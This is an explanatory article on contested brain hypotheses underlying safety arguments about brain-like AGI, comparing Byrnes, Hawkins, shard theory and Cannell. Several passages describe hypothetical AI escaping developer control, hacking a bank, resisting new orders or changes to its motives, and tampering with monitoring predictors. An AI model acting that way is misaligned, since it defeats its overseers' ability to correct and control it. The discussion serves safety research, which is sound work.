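# Contested neuroscience hypotheses behind safety claims about brain-like AGI

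## What is brain-like AGI, and what picture of the brain does it assume?

Brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence) is a hypothetical AI with at least human-level general ability that learns and makes decisions by the same main principles as the brain, whatever hardware it runs on. Because nobody has built one, some AI safety researchers base their arguments about how it would behave and what could go wrong on claims about the brain. Neuroscientists dispute several of these claims.

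The most developed version comes from Steven Byrnes, whom an essay in the magazine Asterisk describes as a physicist turned AI safety researcher. In the abstract of his book-length *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Byrnes supposes that someone builds an AGI that learns and thinks on principles similar to the brain's. He says that how to use such an AGI safely is an open technical problem.

### What the term covers

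In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes defines brain-like AGI by the algorithms it uses. Humans invented language, science and technology with nobody to copy from, and they start large projects and carry them through. He attributes these abilities to some set of algorithmic tricks in the brain, and a brain-like AGI would use the same tricks to do the same kinds of things. The definition leaves out several other things that the name might suggest.

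The definition of brain-like AGI leaves out whole brain emulation, which would copy one particular brain in detail, including its memories and character. A brain-like AGI would learn the way the brain does but would have to acquire its own memories. The definition also leaves out neuromorphic hardware, chips whose circuits imitate neurons. In The Transmitter's *How neuromorphic computing could improve AI* (2026), Mihai Petrovici explains how such chips could speed up AI and brain simulations and cut their energy use. These are gains in engineering efficiency. The chips could run an algorithm quite unlike the brain's, and ordinary chips could run a brain-like AGI. Nor does the definition require human-like drives.

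Byrnes argues that brain-like AGI would differ from a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind today's chatbots, in why it produces skilful output. An LLM first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of human writing. When it produces something skilful, he says, 99% of the explanation is that a human would write this in similar circumstances. For a brain-like AGI, 99% of the explanation would be that the output belongs to a plan the AI wants to carry out, and that it wants this because of the rewards it has received. The 99% is a guess, and Byrnes warned in the same essay that it might stop holding for LLMs as developers train them more by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers. A second difference is that a brain keeps learning all its life, whereas developers normally fix an LLM's stored knowledge when training ends.

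Byrnes thinks that brain-like AGI is coming and that LLMs will not reach full general intelligence first. He still held this view in December 2026, when *My AGI safety research* put the "secret sauce" of human intelligence in a big, "uniform-ish" learning algorithm centred on the cortex and more powerful than LLMs. Plenty of AI researchers disagree, and Asterisk points out that if they are right, his model of the brain has little to offer AI safety. Work on the algorithm is going on regardless. *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, a June 2026 paper by the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly, requires any account of this learning to approximate a learning algorithm that scales to human-level intelligence and to show in detail how known brain circuits could run it.

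### The parts of the brain

Byrnes divides up the brain by whether each part has to learn before its output is useful to the animal. He calls the parts that have to learn first the Learning Subsystem, and the rest, which the genes mostly fix, the Steering Subsystem.

| Part | Location and best-known roles | Byrnes's sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Cortex | Folded outer sheet of the brain; perception, language, planning, voluntary movement. It includes the hippocampus, a curled inner strip vital for remembering events | Learning |
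| Striatum | Large mass deep under the cortex; habits, motivation, choice between actions | Learning |
| Cerebellum | Separate, ridged structure beneath the back of the cortex; smooth, well-timed movement | Learning |
| Amygdala | Almond-shaped cluster deep in each side of the brain; fear and other emotional learning | Learning (part cortex, part striatum) |
| Hypothalamus | Small region at the base of the brain; hunger, thirst, body temperature, hormones | Steering |
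| Brainstem | Stalk that joins the brain to the spinal cord; breathing, heartbeat, many reflexes | Steering |
| Midbrain dopamine neurons | Small clusters near the top of the brainstem; they release the chemical dopamine in the striatum, cortex and elsewhere | Steering, as part of the brainstem |

In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised 2026), Byrnes assigns more than 90% of the human brain's volume to the Learning Subsystem and less than 10% to the Steering Subsystem. The learning share includes about 80% for the cortex and striatum together and about 10% for the cerebellum. In 2024 he lowered this share from 96% after deciding that the pallidum, a structure next to the striatum, and the thalamus, a relay that works closely with the cortex, did not clearly belong on the learning side. He expects other small exceptions to turn up.

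### Learning from scratch

Byrnes says that a part of the brain learns from scratch if its outputs are at first no more useful to the animal than random outputs would be, and become useful only through learning within the animal's lifetime. His simplest example is a blank flash drive, which holds nothing useful until somebody stores data on it. Another is an artificial neural network that starts with random connection strengths. In the brain, this learning can begin before birth, because a fetus already has sounds, movements and bodily sensations to learn from.

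On Byrnes's account, the genes supply the cortex with its learning rules, its rules for turning what it has learned into outputs, its large-scale wiring, and settings such as how fast each area learns and at what age. All of these can be intricate, so his account is far from the old idea of the mind as a blank slate. Similarly, engineers build image-recognition networks whose wiring favours patterns among neighbouring pixels. This helps enormously, but a network with random connection strengths still recognises nothing until it is trained.

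Learning from scratch is compatible with innate behavior, so the idea doesn't favor nurture over nature. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can innately judge whether a song is good but has no instructions for singing one. A circuit that learns from scratch could use those judgments to learn the song by trial and error. Every bird of the species would end up singing it, and a naturalist would rightly call it innate.

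Plasticity, the neuroscientist's word for any lasting change in the brain's connections or cells, is a much broader notion than learning from scratch. For example, a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus makes a mouse more aggressive the more fights it has won. This change works like a tally, perhaps a single adjustable number in a circuit that the genes otherwise lay down. Byrnes offers two rough tests for telling learning from scratch apart from other plasticity. The first is whether experience changes a few quantities or millions, and the second is whether a bigger version of the circuit would work better after training. The second test hardly makes sense for a tally of fights. He allows for a grey area between the two categories. Discovering plasticity in the hypothalamus would therefore not by itself show that the hypothalamus learns from scratch.

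One commenter on Byrnes's post questioned the definition of learning from scratch. A computer scientist can say exactly when a network's training begins, but a brain could count as "initialised" when the first synapses form, when the surplus ones have gone, or at birth. Growth and learning overlap, so where to draw the line might be a matter of taste. Byrnes responded with a question about software: if somebody wrote a program that did the useful things the cortex does, for the same reasons, might that program learn from scratch? The commenter agreed that it might, but still doubted that the cortex would have evolved without a head start. Byrnes's reply probably keeps the concept usable for discussing AGI, but it replaces the question of what a baby's cortex contains with the question of what a program could do without, and the two could have different answers.

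### Steering, and the vocabulary of reinforcement learning

*Two subsystems* (Byrnes, revised 2026) compares the Steering Subsystem to the part of a tax program that specifies which form goes with which state. The subsystem holds many specific rules suited to one species, such as raising goosebumps when cold or stopping and retreating at the edge of a drop. Some of these rules operate entirely without the cortex. In mice, for example, brainstem circuits trigger escape when a dark shape expands overhead, which usually means a bird.

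The Steering Subsystem also sends the Learning Subsystem the signals that determine what gets learned, which gives it its name. Byrnes suggests that human and squirrel cortex run roughly similar algorithms, but the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and the human's rewards, say, winning status. He calls the example oversimplified.

"Reward" here is a technical term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions lead to good results.

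Marta, new in town and hungry, buys a roll at a bakery on a side street and finds it delicious. Her brain counts eating when hungry as good. That rule is part of her *reward function*, the rules that set how good or bad each outcome is for her, which contains nothing about this town or this bakery. After a few visits, just turning into the side street cheers her up. That reflects her *value function*, a learned estimate of how much reward is likely to follow from the present situation. If the rolls get worse, the street's value will fall, but her reward function will stay the same.

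In this kind of learning, estimates change when predictions turn out to be wrong. Suppose Marta expected a roll worth 2 on some arbitrary scale and got one worth 7. The difference, +5, is a *reward prediction error*, and it raises her estimate. Once she reliably expects 7 and gets 7, the error is zero and her estimate stops changing. An error can also occur before she gets the food. If she smells fresh bread at the corner and her expectation jumps from 2 to 7, that jump can raise the value she assigns to the stretch of road before the corner. *Temporal-difference (TD) learning* updates predictions in this way, by comparing each one with the next.

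One day roadworks block Marta's usual route. She knows how the streets connect, which is part of her *world-model*, and she can use it to work out that if she crosses the footbridge and turns left at the school, she will come out by the bakery. This is *planning*, and it lets her get a roll by a route that has never led to one before. Engineers also separate the *actor*, which selects what to do, from the *critic*, which holds the value function and evaluates how things are going. A system with all these pieces is an "actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning" system. Byrnes places brain-like AGI in that family, though nobody has invented it yet, and says its safety profile is more like that of MuZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, than that of an LLM. Very roughly, he assigns the actor and world-model to the cortex, the critic to the striatum, and the reward function to the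 hypothalamus and brainstem.

Byrnes insists on distinguishing explicit goals from innate drives. Marta's wish to reach the bakery before it closes is an explicit goal, which she could explain to a friend. Her hunger is an *innate drive*, a component of the reward function that the genes specify. Explicit goals such as getting out of debt arise from innate drives together with everything a person has learned, and no circuit in the hypothalamus represents debt. The safety worries begin with the fact that an AGI's programmers would write its reward function and could put anything they liked in it.

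### Is this the triune brain again?

Readers who know the "lizard brain" from popular books may be suspicious of this picture. That idea comes from the triune brain theory, which Paul MacLean and Carl Sagan popularised in the 1960s and 1970s. In this theory, evolution added three layers in turn: a reptilian core (the brainstem and the basal ganglia, which include the striatum), an emotional "limbic system" around it (the amygdala, hippocampus and hypothalamus), and a rational neocortex (the six-layered part of the cortex) on top. Byrnes calls the theory rubbish. It groups together parts that share neither a function nor an origin in the embryo. Its history is also wrong, since the earliest vertebrates already had precursors of all three layers half a billion years ago.

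Byrnes admits that his picture resembles the triune brain model, but he divides the brain by whether a part learns from scratch, not by its evolutionary age. He therefore groups the striatum, which the triune model places in the reptilian core, with the cortex. He splits up the limbic system, grouping the hippocampus and amygdala with the cortex and the hypothalamus with the brainstem. He holds that both of the resulting subsystems are ancient and that both have grown more elaborate. He also doesn't treat them as reason and passion fighting for control, since a hunger striker's devotion to a cause and longing for dinner each depend on both subsystems.

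Byrnes argues that species do differ in the proportion of the brain that is telencephalon, which is mostly cortex and striatum. The telencephalon makes up 87% of the brain in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 51% in chickens, 45% in crocodiles and 22% in frogs. He infers that flexible intelligence needs a greatly enlarged Learning Subsystem. The trend is consistent with this, but it would also be consistent with a cortex full of inborn specialised circuits, so it is weak evidence that the enlarged part learns from scratch.

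### Four separate claims

Four hypotheses about the brain carry most of the weight in the arguments about safety, and neuroscientists dispute all of them to some degree.

1. **Cortical uniformity:** all parts of the cortex run more or less the same learning and inference algorithm, with different settings, wiring and inputs.
2. **Learning from scratch:** the cortex, striatum and cerebellum start with outputs that are no use to the animal and become useful only through learning within its lifetime.
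3. **Innate steering:** circuits that the genes specify, mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, supply the reward function from which all our goals directly or indirectly come.
4. **Dopamine as a teaching signal:** dopamine neurons in the midbrain broadcast a reward prediction error, and other parts of the brain learn from it.

Any of these hypotheses could be false independently of the others, although people who accept one often accept the rest. For example, Byrnes writes that the cortex could have 50,000 wildly different learning algorithms in 50,000 parts and still learn from scratch, provided that each algorithm started out useless. Strong evidence against uniformity would therefore do little to weaken the learning-from-scratch hypothesis.

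Byrnes cannot see how cortical uniformity would work without learning from scratch. If one algorithm handles vision in one part of the cortex and language in another, he thinks the obvious source of the difference is different training. But he also describes a rival view that seems to allow uniformity without learning from scratch. Some researchers speak of "evolutionary pretraining", meaning that the cortex runs a learning algorithm whose starting connections evolution has already tuned. The idea that different areas run the same algorithm from different inborn starting points is coherent, whether or not the evidence supports it.

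Learning from scratch also supports the third hypothesis but doesn't establish it. If more than nine-tenths of the brain is initially useless, anything useful an animal does before it has learned anything must come from the rest. That requires innate reflexes in the hypothalamus and brainstem, but it doesn't show that these regions also set the goals a person pursues as an adult. And someone who thinks the cortex is full of inborn knowledge can still agree that hunger starts in the hypothalamus.

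Of the four hypotheses, the one about dopamine is the most independent of the others. Byrnes proposes that the Steering Subsystem sends up hundreds or even thousands of distinct training signals, of which overall reward is one, so his account of steering could be right even if the dopamine hypothesis is wrong. Dopamine could also carry a perfect reward prediction error even if the cortex knew a great deal at birth.

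## Which safety arguments depend on which claims about the brain?

Byrnes makes five arguments about the safety of brain-like AGI. Each combines claims about the brain with claims about engineering and guesses about what AI developers will do. A claim about the brain is *required* if the argument fails without it, *supporting* if it makes the conclusion more likely but the argument could hold without it, and *illustrative* if it only helps people understand the argument, in which case refuting it weakens the argument very little.

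### An ill-chosen reward function

In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes sorts the possible contents of an AGI's reward function into three groups. The first group is the few drives that are probably necessary for intelligence. He expects an AGI to need curiosity early in training, and perhaps a drive to pay attention to people, speech and technology, since an AGI with only curiosity might spend forever finding patterns in the shapes of clouds. The second group is the other human drives, such as hunger, disgust and the *social instincts*, his name for the innate drives that he thinks underlie compassion, guilt, the wish for approval and similar motives. The third group is drives that no animal has had but a programmer could invent.

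Byrnes expects developers to include the drives that intelligence needs, because otherwise the AGI won't work. He expects them to leave out the social instincts, because nobody knows how the brain produces them and an AGI can work without them. He expects developers to replace these instincts with drives they invent themselves.

In an example from Byrnes, a company wants an AI to make it richer, so its engineers write a reward function that goes up with the company's bank balance. This works well until the AI is clever enough to borrow huge sums or hack into the bank's website. The engineers would stop it if they could, so the AI also has a reason to escape their control. Byrnes thinks such an AI could plausibly end up wanting to kill everyone.

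The argument runs like this:

1. A brain-like AGI gets all its goals, directly or indirectly, from its reward function and what it learns. (The matching claim about the brain, innate steering, is required.)
2. An AGI could have full general intelligence without the social instincts. (A claim about human psychology, also required.)
3. Developers can write any reward function they like, and by default they will write one that gets impressive results soon. (Not about the brain.)
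4. An AGI with that kind of reward function will not care about people, and will resist human control once it can. (Not about the brain.)

Conclusion: by default, brain-like AGI will be dangerously indifferent to human welfare.

This argument does not depend on which part of the brain supplies the rewards. If the innate drives turned out to be in a structure near the hypothalamus instead of in the hypothalamus itself, an AGI's programmers would still have to write a reward function. The argument would be weaker if the cortex could produce kindness on its own, perhaps as a side effect of learning how other people think, because developers who copied the cortex would then get kindness without having to design rewards for it. The hypothesis that the cortex learns from scratch supports the argument by ruling out innate kindness in the cortex. The dopamine hypothesis supports it by identifying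 a signal that carries reward to the parts of the brain that learn, although any other such signal would do.

Byrnes's evidence that intelligence doesn't need the social instincts comes from people who have unusual ones. He has known a couple of high-functioning sociopaths who understood language, science and themselves, and carried out elaborate plans. Such people can answer quiz questions about honour and justice correctly, but neither motivates them. He also mentions people with autism or schizophrenia, and a patient known as SM, who has no amygdala and more or less lacks negative social emotions. He concedes that sociopaths have some social instincts, since manipulating people interests them more than manipulating toys. So his cases show that intelligence survives a drastic change in the social instincts, but not that it would develop in someone who had none. The weaker finding is probably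 enough for the safety argument, because sociopaths lack the instincts that protect other people.

### Goals that code can't refer to

Now suppose developers with better intentions want an AGI that wants to cure Alzheimer's disease. *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* explains why they can't just write that into the code. When training starts, an AGI that learns from scratch has no concept of Alzheimer's. After enough training it has one, but the concept is a pattern somewhere in a huge store of unlabelled learned data, so the developers have no name or address for it to put in the reward function.

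1. The goals that people would want an AGI to have, such as curing a disease or being helpful, involve abstract concepts. (Not about the brain.)
2. The AGI learns those concepts itself and stores them without labels. (Learning from scratch is required, at least for the concepts in question.)
3. Developers can't reliably find and read the concepts inside the trained system. (Not about the brain.)

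Conclusion: developers can't give an AGI such a goal simply by writing code that refers to it.

Byrnes uses evolution to illustrate the problem. Natural selection favours people who leave many descendants, but genes can't attach a reward to the concept of having descendants, because they can't specify in advance which neurons will represent it, and some people never acquire the concept. He thinks a mouse's innate reflex for escaping from birds can't rely on the visual cortex for the same reason, so the brainstem needs its own visual circuits.

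Byrnes supports interpretability research, which tries to understand what goes on inside trained networks, but gives four reasons not to count on it. Some of what an AGI learns may be impossible to describe, like the thousands of tricks that a charismatic salesperson uses without being able to name them. Even if careful study could explain any single item, there would be millions of them. A brain-like AGI would also keep learning, so explanations of its concepts might go out of date. And a company that kept stopping its AGI to inspect it could lose out to a careless rival running 100,000 AGIs at full speed.

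The number of items matters less if developers only want to install one goal, because they need to find only the concepts in that goal. Checking that the AGI had no other goals would require reading far more. Continual learning is a harder problem, and it affects brain-like AGI more than it affects a chatbot whose stored knowledge stays fixed.

This argument requires much less than Byrnes's full hypothesis about learning from scratch. Nobody thinks evolution gave us an inborn concept of Alzheimer's disease, so even people who believe the cortex is full of innate knowledge should accept the argument for a goal involving that disease. The hypothesis matters more for a goal such as not hurting anyone. If babies are born with a cortex that already represents people and their distress, the genes may be able to refer to those concepts, and a developer who copied the arrangement could perhaps do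 the same.

### How soon someone could find the algorithm

Byrnes disputes the popular view that the brain is so complicated that brain-like AGI must be centuries away. He argues that developers could build it without understanding an adult brain. They would have to understand how the brain learns, add the few drives that intelligence needs, and then do the engineering.

1. The parts of the brain that matter most for intelligence get their content by learning. (Learning from scratch is required.)
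2. A learning algorithm is far simpler than what it learns. (Not about the brain.)
3. Developers can copy some of the brain's innate complexity from the neuroscience literature and do without the rest. (A further claim about the brain, required.)
4. The innate drives that intelligence needs are few and fairly easy to build. (A further claim about the brain, required.)
5. Scaling up, debugging and training will add only a couple of years. (Not about the brain.)

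Conclusion: brain-like AGI could arrive within years or decades, perhaps with little warning.

Engineers can write down the learning algorithm for an image-recognition network, but nobody could write by hand everything that the trained network contains. Byrnes also argues from quantum mechanics, which people invented although it resembles nothing in the world where humans evolved. He can see how an algorithm based on broad regularities, such as that patterns tend to recur and that things often consist of other things, might produce such a theory, but not how a collection of special-purpose tricks could.

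Byrnes admits that the brain's large-scale wiring may be complicated, citing Glasser and colleagues (2016), who distinguished 180 areas in the cortex. But intelligence doesn't seem to need all of it. Some infants recover fully from brain damage, and some people live independently and hold down jobs without a cerebellum. A drive to attend to human language would need only a program that can tell speech from other sounds, which is trivial with today's tools. The innate steering hypothesis supports his case, because developers can leave out any drive that sits outside the learning algorithm. Byrnes says a competent researcher might get the necessary drives right after a couple of tries, but that it might also be very hard. If he has to name a figure, he expects superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, though he says it could take more or less time.

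Cortical uniformity would make the brain's learning algorithm easier to reverse-engineer, but Byrnes writes that he doesn't think anything in his discussion of that difficulty depends on uniformity "being true, let alone strictly true". An example with invented numbers can test this. Twenty teams of scientists are at work, and each team needs two years to work out one learning algorithm. If the whole cortex runs one algorithm, the work takes two years. If each of the 180 areas runs an unrelated algorithm, it takes 18 years. If there are 50,000 different algorithms, which learning from scratch would allow, it takes 5,000 years. In that last case, brain-like AGI would be a very long way off even if each algorithm were far simpler than what it learns.

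Real algorithms would probably share some features, so the later ones would take less time. Developers might also need only a few of them. The quantum mechanics argument suggests that some part of the brain runs something very general, and an AGI might not need the specialised algorithms elsewhere. But then the argument depends on the claim that a few algorithms produce general intelligence, which is a looser form of uniformity.

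Whether Byrnes's statement holds depends on which conclusion he wants to reach. In the passage where he makes it, he says only that nobody should rule out success within 20 years, or even five, and that it might also take 100. Uniformity supports that conclusion but isn't required for it, since it's enough that nobody can rule out a cortex with few algorithms. His forecast of 5 to 25 years is a stronger claim. It requires that an AGI actually need only a few algorithms, which is something like a loose version of uniformity.

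### Borrowing human social instincts

If developers are likely to leave out the social instincts, one remedy is to find out how those instincts work and build in suitable versions. Byrnes argues that the wish to behave ethically has to rest on something a person finds motivating in itself. If someone told you to put pebbles in your ears, and the only reason they gave was that your ears have no pebbles in them and really should, you would understand them but feel no wish to do it. An AGI without social instincts might respond to appeals to fairness in the same way.

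1. Human compassion and sense of fairness grow out of innate drives. (Innate steering is required.)
2. The circuits behind those drives are simple enough for scientists to work out and for programmers to imitate. (A further claim about the brain, required.)
3. Suitably adapted, the drives would have similar effects in a machine with a different body and upbringing. (Partly about the brain, required.)
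4. Scientists will manage this before somebody builds an AGI that gets out of control. (Not about the brain.)

Conclusion: developers could give an AGI motives like human compassion.

Byrnes offers this as a research direction. He thinks copying human social instincts exactly would be a terrible idea, since nobody wants an AGI with bloodlust, teenage angst or a craving for status. The instincts also aren't enough by themselves. They normally operate in a human body that grows up in a human culture, and children who grow up without human company turn out badly, so developers would have to design the AGI's upbringing as well as its drives.

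The weakest point is the claim that the circuits are simple enough. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes says it is entirely possible that they are a "frightfully complicated mess". Elsewhere he has guessed that describing the brain's reward circuits might take tens of thousands of lines of pseudocode. That is far smaller than a trained network with a billion parameters, though far larger than the reward functions in published reinforcement learning research.

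Learning from scratch is a supporting premise, because if the cortex also contained inborn social knowledge, developers might have to copy that too. The dopamine hypothesis is another, because it offers a way for the drives to shape what a person learns. But innate steering is indispensable both here and to the argument about indifference, so evidence against it would remove one reason for fear and one possible remedy.

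### Monitoring and adjusting motives

Byrnes's last argument involves *Thought Assessors*, his name for hypothesised circuits that each learn to predict one signal of the Steering Subsystem from thoughts in the cortex. One might predict a sweet taste and another pain. An AGI could have a similar predictor for each of its drives, and the developers could read these predictors.

Suppose an AGI has a drive for curiosity and a drive to be helpful, and adds up the predicted rewards from each. It can either study an odd signal in some data or finish a report for its user. Studying the signal scores 8 for curiosity and 1 for helpfulness, a total of 9. The report scores 2 and 6, a total of 8, so the AGI prefers the signal. The developers can see that curiosity led to this preference even if they can't understand the plan. If they halve the weight on curiosity, the signal scores 5 and the report 7,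 and the AGI immediately prefers the report, with no retraining. Byrnes compares this to the way nausea can make even the idea of cake unappealing.

1. Separate predictors estimate how far each of the AGI's thoughts will satisfy each of its drives. (The claim that the brain has such predictors is illustrative.)
2. Those estimates determine which plans the AGI prefers, through a formula that its developers wrote and can change. (The matching claim about the brain is illustrative.)
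3. The estimates remain accurate when the AGI is very capable. (Not about the brain.)
4. The AGI doesn't interfere with the predictors or the formula. (Not about the brain.)

Conclusion: developers could use the predictors to monitor an AGI's motives and to change them immediately.

The brain only illustrates this design. As Byrnes points out, engineers can build such predictors into any reinforcement learning system with a learned value function, brain-like or not, so the design will be available even if nobody ever finds a Thought Assessor in the human brain.

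The problem is one of engineering. Byrnes calls the method "ersatz interpretability" because it answers only a fixed list of questions, such as whether a thought has to do with eating. He says that whether the answers would stay reliable in a very powerful AGI is the same question as whether its learned motives match its reward function, which is an unsolved problem. An AGI with plans for the future would also want to control the adjustments itself, since a change in its motives could stop it from carrying out those plans. Byrnes has no detailed plan for using real-time adjustment, and offers it as a feature that someone else might find a use for.

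### Jeff Hawkins and the cortex as a map

Others start from similar neuroscience and worry less. One is Jeff Hawkins, a brain theorist whose writing helped lead Byrnes to his own two-part picture of the brain. Hawkins's book *A Thousand Brains* (2021) compares the neocortex to a map, which has no goals of its own but which people can use to do good or harm.

1. The neocortex learns a model of the world and has no goals of its own. (Innate steering is required, and learning from scratch is supporting.)
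2. Greed, the will to survive and other troublesome drives come from older parts of the brain. (Innate steering is required.)
3. Developers can build a useful AGI from a copy of the neocortex, with only such motives as they choose to add. (Partly about the brain, required.)
4. They can choose motives and safeguards that keep the machine under control. (Not about the brain.)

Conclusion: intelligent machines won't escape human control and cause a catastrophe.

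Byrnes agrees that a cortex by itself would do nothing dangerous, but replies in *Two subsystems* that "a cortex by itself was never the plan". Hawkins wants machines that get things done, such as robots that do construction work on Mars instead of lying around in the sun. Such robots need a steering subsystem as well as a cortex, and their safety depends on what their designers put into that subsystem. Byrnes complains that Hawkins shows little interest in what that subsystem should contain, though he admits his summary of Hawkins may be a bit mean.

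Hawkins expects intelligent machines to have safeguards like those in some cars, which already brake for an obstacle even when the driver's foot is on the accelerator. He also asks why anybody would design a machine that accepted its first order and ignored all the others. Byrnes answers that a machine could behave this way without being designed to. A robot that wants only to fetch coffee can foresee that if it hears a new order to fetch tea, the coffee will never arrive, so it has a reason not to listen. A simple safety device may also fail to hold back a much cleverer machine that wants to get round it.

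Hawkins and Byrnes therefore agree on most of the neuroscience but disagree about whether safe motives are easy to engineer and where our better motives come from. Hawkins describes people as intelligent minds in the neocortex, trapped with an "ignorant brute" of an old brain that could ruin their plans for a better future. Byrnes objects that if the neocortex has no goals, it can't have hopes for the future or plot against the rest of the brain. He thinks curiosity about the universe comes from the Steering Subsystem, just as hunger does.

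Another defense of Hawkins takes the map literally and proposes that developers might build a cortex without rewards, which would answer questions and want nothing. The idea attracted Byrnes for a month or two. He gave it up partly because he came to think that reward helps determine what a person thinks next, so a mind without it would be bad at breaking down hard problems and abandoning dead ends. He remains open to being wrong. A safe version of Hawkins's machine looks more feasible if the cortex can think well without reward than if reward guides thinking as well as action.

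### Shard theory and the hope from human values

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner also assume that the brain learns its content and that innate rewards train it. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarises their theory. It comes from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, where Turner was then a postdoctoral researcher.

In shard theory, a *shard* is an influence on a person's decisions that certain situations activate. For example, Ravi tells a joke and his friend smiles. The smile triggers a reward in Ravi's brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to see the friend and tell the joke. After this happens many times, Ravi has a friendship shard, which influences his choices when friends are involved. On this theory, a person's values are a large collection of shards.

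1. The genes can't refer to concepts that the brain has yet to learn, so innate rewards have to be simple. (Learning from scratch is required.)
2. Simple innate rewards, acting on a brain that learns, nevertheless produced human values, including concern for other people. (Innate steering is required, and the dopamine hypothesis is supporting.)
3. Values made of many parts can survive mistakes in some of the parts. (A claim about human psychology, required.)
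4. Developers can guide a similar process in an AI. (Not about the brain.)

Conclusion: an AGI could come to have good enough values without anybody specifying them exactly.

*Inner alignment failure is the only process in the known universe*, an essay about Pope's theory, argues that values are robust. ("Inner alignment failure" means a mismatch between what training rewards and what the trained system ends up wanting.) On this account, human values look complicated because they result from bargains among many fairly simple circuits, and the exact strength of each circuit doesn't affect the outcome much. In the essay's example, you would probably get along fine with a version of yourself who grew up with the innate responses to scuttling spiders and small fluffy animals swapped.

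You probably would, but the swap doesn't change how you feel about people. Sociopaths are a harder case because their unusual drives concern other people, and it is much less clear that everyone else could get along with a very powerful sociopath. The theory may be right that values survive many small errors, but that may not protect against an error in the part that matters most.

Turner and Byrnes both hold that the genes can't refer directly to learned concepts, but they disagree about what this implies. Turner treats it as a mystery that people almost always care about others even though the genes can't build a circuit that detects and rewards thoughts about people. He and Pope see its solution as a model for training AI. Byrnes thinks evolution found indirect ways to build specialised social drives, and that an AGI won't care about people unless somebody builds something similar into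 it. The smile in CHAI's example fits either view. If a friend's smile is innately rewarding, the example already contains a social instinct. If Ravi learned to enjoy smiles because they came with food and comfort when he was a baby, simpler rewards may be enough.

This disagreement helps explain why Pope and Byrnes differ so much in outlook, though it surely isn't the only cause. In 2023 Pope estimated the probability of doom at around 5%. In the 2026 revision of *Two subsystems*, Byrnes's best guess is that human extinction is likely "the way things are looking right now".

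### Jacob Cannell and the universal learning machine

Jacob Cannell gives learning an even larger role. In his 2015 essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, he proposes that the only innate parts of the mind are the machinery for learning and reward, a rough initial architecture and a small library of simple circuits. He estimates that culture and experience supply 99.999% of the adult mind.

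1. One general learning algorithm builds nearly all of the adult mind. (Cortical uniformity and learning from scratch are both required.)
2. What a learner becomes therefore depends mainly on its training data, and its innate rewards make little difference. (A further claim about the brain, required.)
3. AGI will use a similar algorithm and learn from similar data. (Not about the brain.)

Conclusion: by default an AGI's mind will resemble a human one, and the best way to control the outcome is to control the training.

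Cannell's safety argument depends more on cortical uniformity than Byrnes's does. If the cortex ran many specialised algorithms, an AGI with a single general algorithm might learn from the same data as a human child and still end up with a very different mind.

Cannell suggests raising AIs in virtual worlds, beginning with low-tech ones that contain no computers. Designs that turned out well would move on to high-tech virtual worlds, and finally to the real one. The AIs must not know they are in a simulation, and humans could search automatic logs of their thoughts. He doesn't claim this is sufficient, since developers would still need a way to give an AI good values. He recommends studying how people acquire theirs.

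Cannell's definition of a universal learning machine includes an initial reward function, which is hard to square with his claim that in the end data is "all that matters". AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and was rewarded for winning. Byrnes points out that a program that saw the same positions and followed the same rules, but was rewarded for losing, would become very good at losing. Cannell's conclusion depends on the human reward function being so simple that developers could hardly get it wrong.

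In *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, Byrnes lists where he and Cannell agree and disagree. He has placed Cannell at one extreme on the complexity of the brain's reward circuits, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller at the other, and himself somewhere in the middle. Byrnes and Cannell are closer on timing. Cannell wrote in 2015 that AGI could be "surprisingly close, and may appear suddenly", perhaps once artificial networks had about as many neurons and connections as the brain.

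### The arguments and the four hypotheses

Learning from scratch and innate steering are each required by four of these eight arguments. Only Cannell's argument depends on uniformity in close to its full form. None requires dopamine in particular to carry the reward signal.

| Argument | Cortical uniformity | Learning from scratch | Innate steering | Dopamine as a teaching signal | Other claims about the brain or mind |
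|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes: an ill-chosen reward function leads to indifference | Not used | Supporting | Required | Supporting | Intelligence doesn't need the usual social instincts (required) |
| Byrnes: code can't refer to learned goals | Not used | Required, for the concepts in the goal | Illustrative | Not used | None |
| Byrnes: someone could find the algorithm within decades | Supporting; a loose version is required for the 5-to-25-year forecast | Required | Supporting | Not used | Developers can copy or omit most innate complexity, and intelligence needs few drives (both required) |
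| Byrnes: developers could adapt human social instincts | Not used | Supporting | Required | Supporting | The circuits are simple enough to imitate and would work in a machine (both required) |
| Byrnes: Thought Assessors could reveal and adjust motives | Not used | Not used | Illustrative | Not used | The brain has Thought Assessors (illustrative) |
| Hawkins: a cortex has no dangerous goals | Not used | Supporting | Required | Counts against the argument if reward also guides thinking | A cortex is useful with only the motives that designers add (required) |
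| Shard theory: simple rewards can produce good values | Not used | Required | Required | Supporting | Innate rewards are simple, and values survive errors in some of their parts (both required) |
| Cannell: controlling the training controls the outcome | Required | Required | Counts against the argument if the innate drives are elaborate | Not used | Innate rewards make little difference to the adult mind (required) |

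## Does the whole cortex run one kind of algorithm?

The idea that the cortex does the same kind of work everywhere comes from the physiologist Vernon Mountcastle. In the mid-1950s he recorded from the part of a cat's cortex that handles touch, and found that neurons directly above and below one another responded to similar stimuli. He called each vertical group a column. In 1978 he proposed that the entire neocortex carries out a single basic operation. *How uniform is the neocortex?*, an essay on forecasting AGI, quotes Jeff Hawkins's retelling of the argument. In his retelling, the areas for hearing, touch, movement and language have the same layers, cell types and connections, and the differences are often so slight that trained anatomists disagree about them. So perhaps every area processes its signals in the same way, and the visual area is visual only because its input comes from the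 eyes. Mountcastle accepted that genes specify which areas connect to which.

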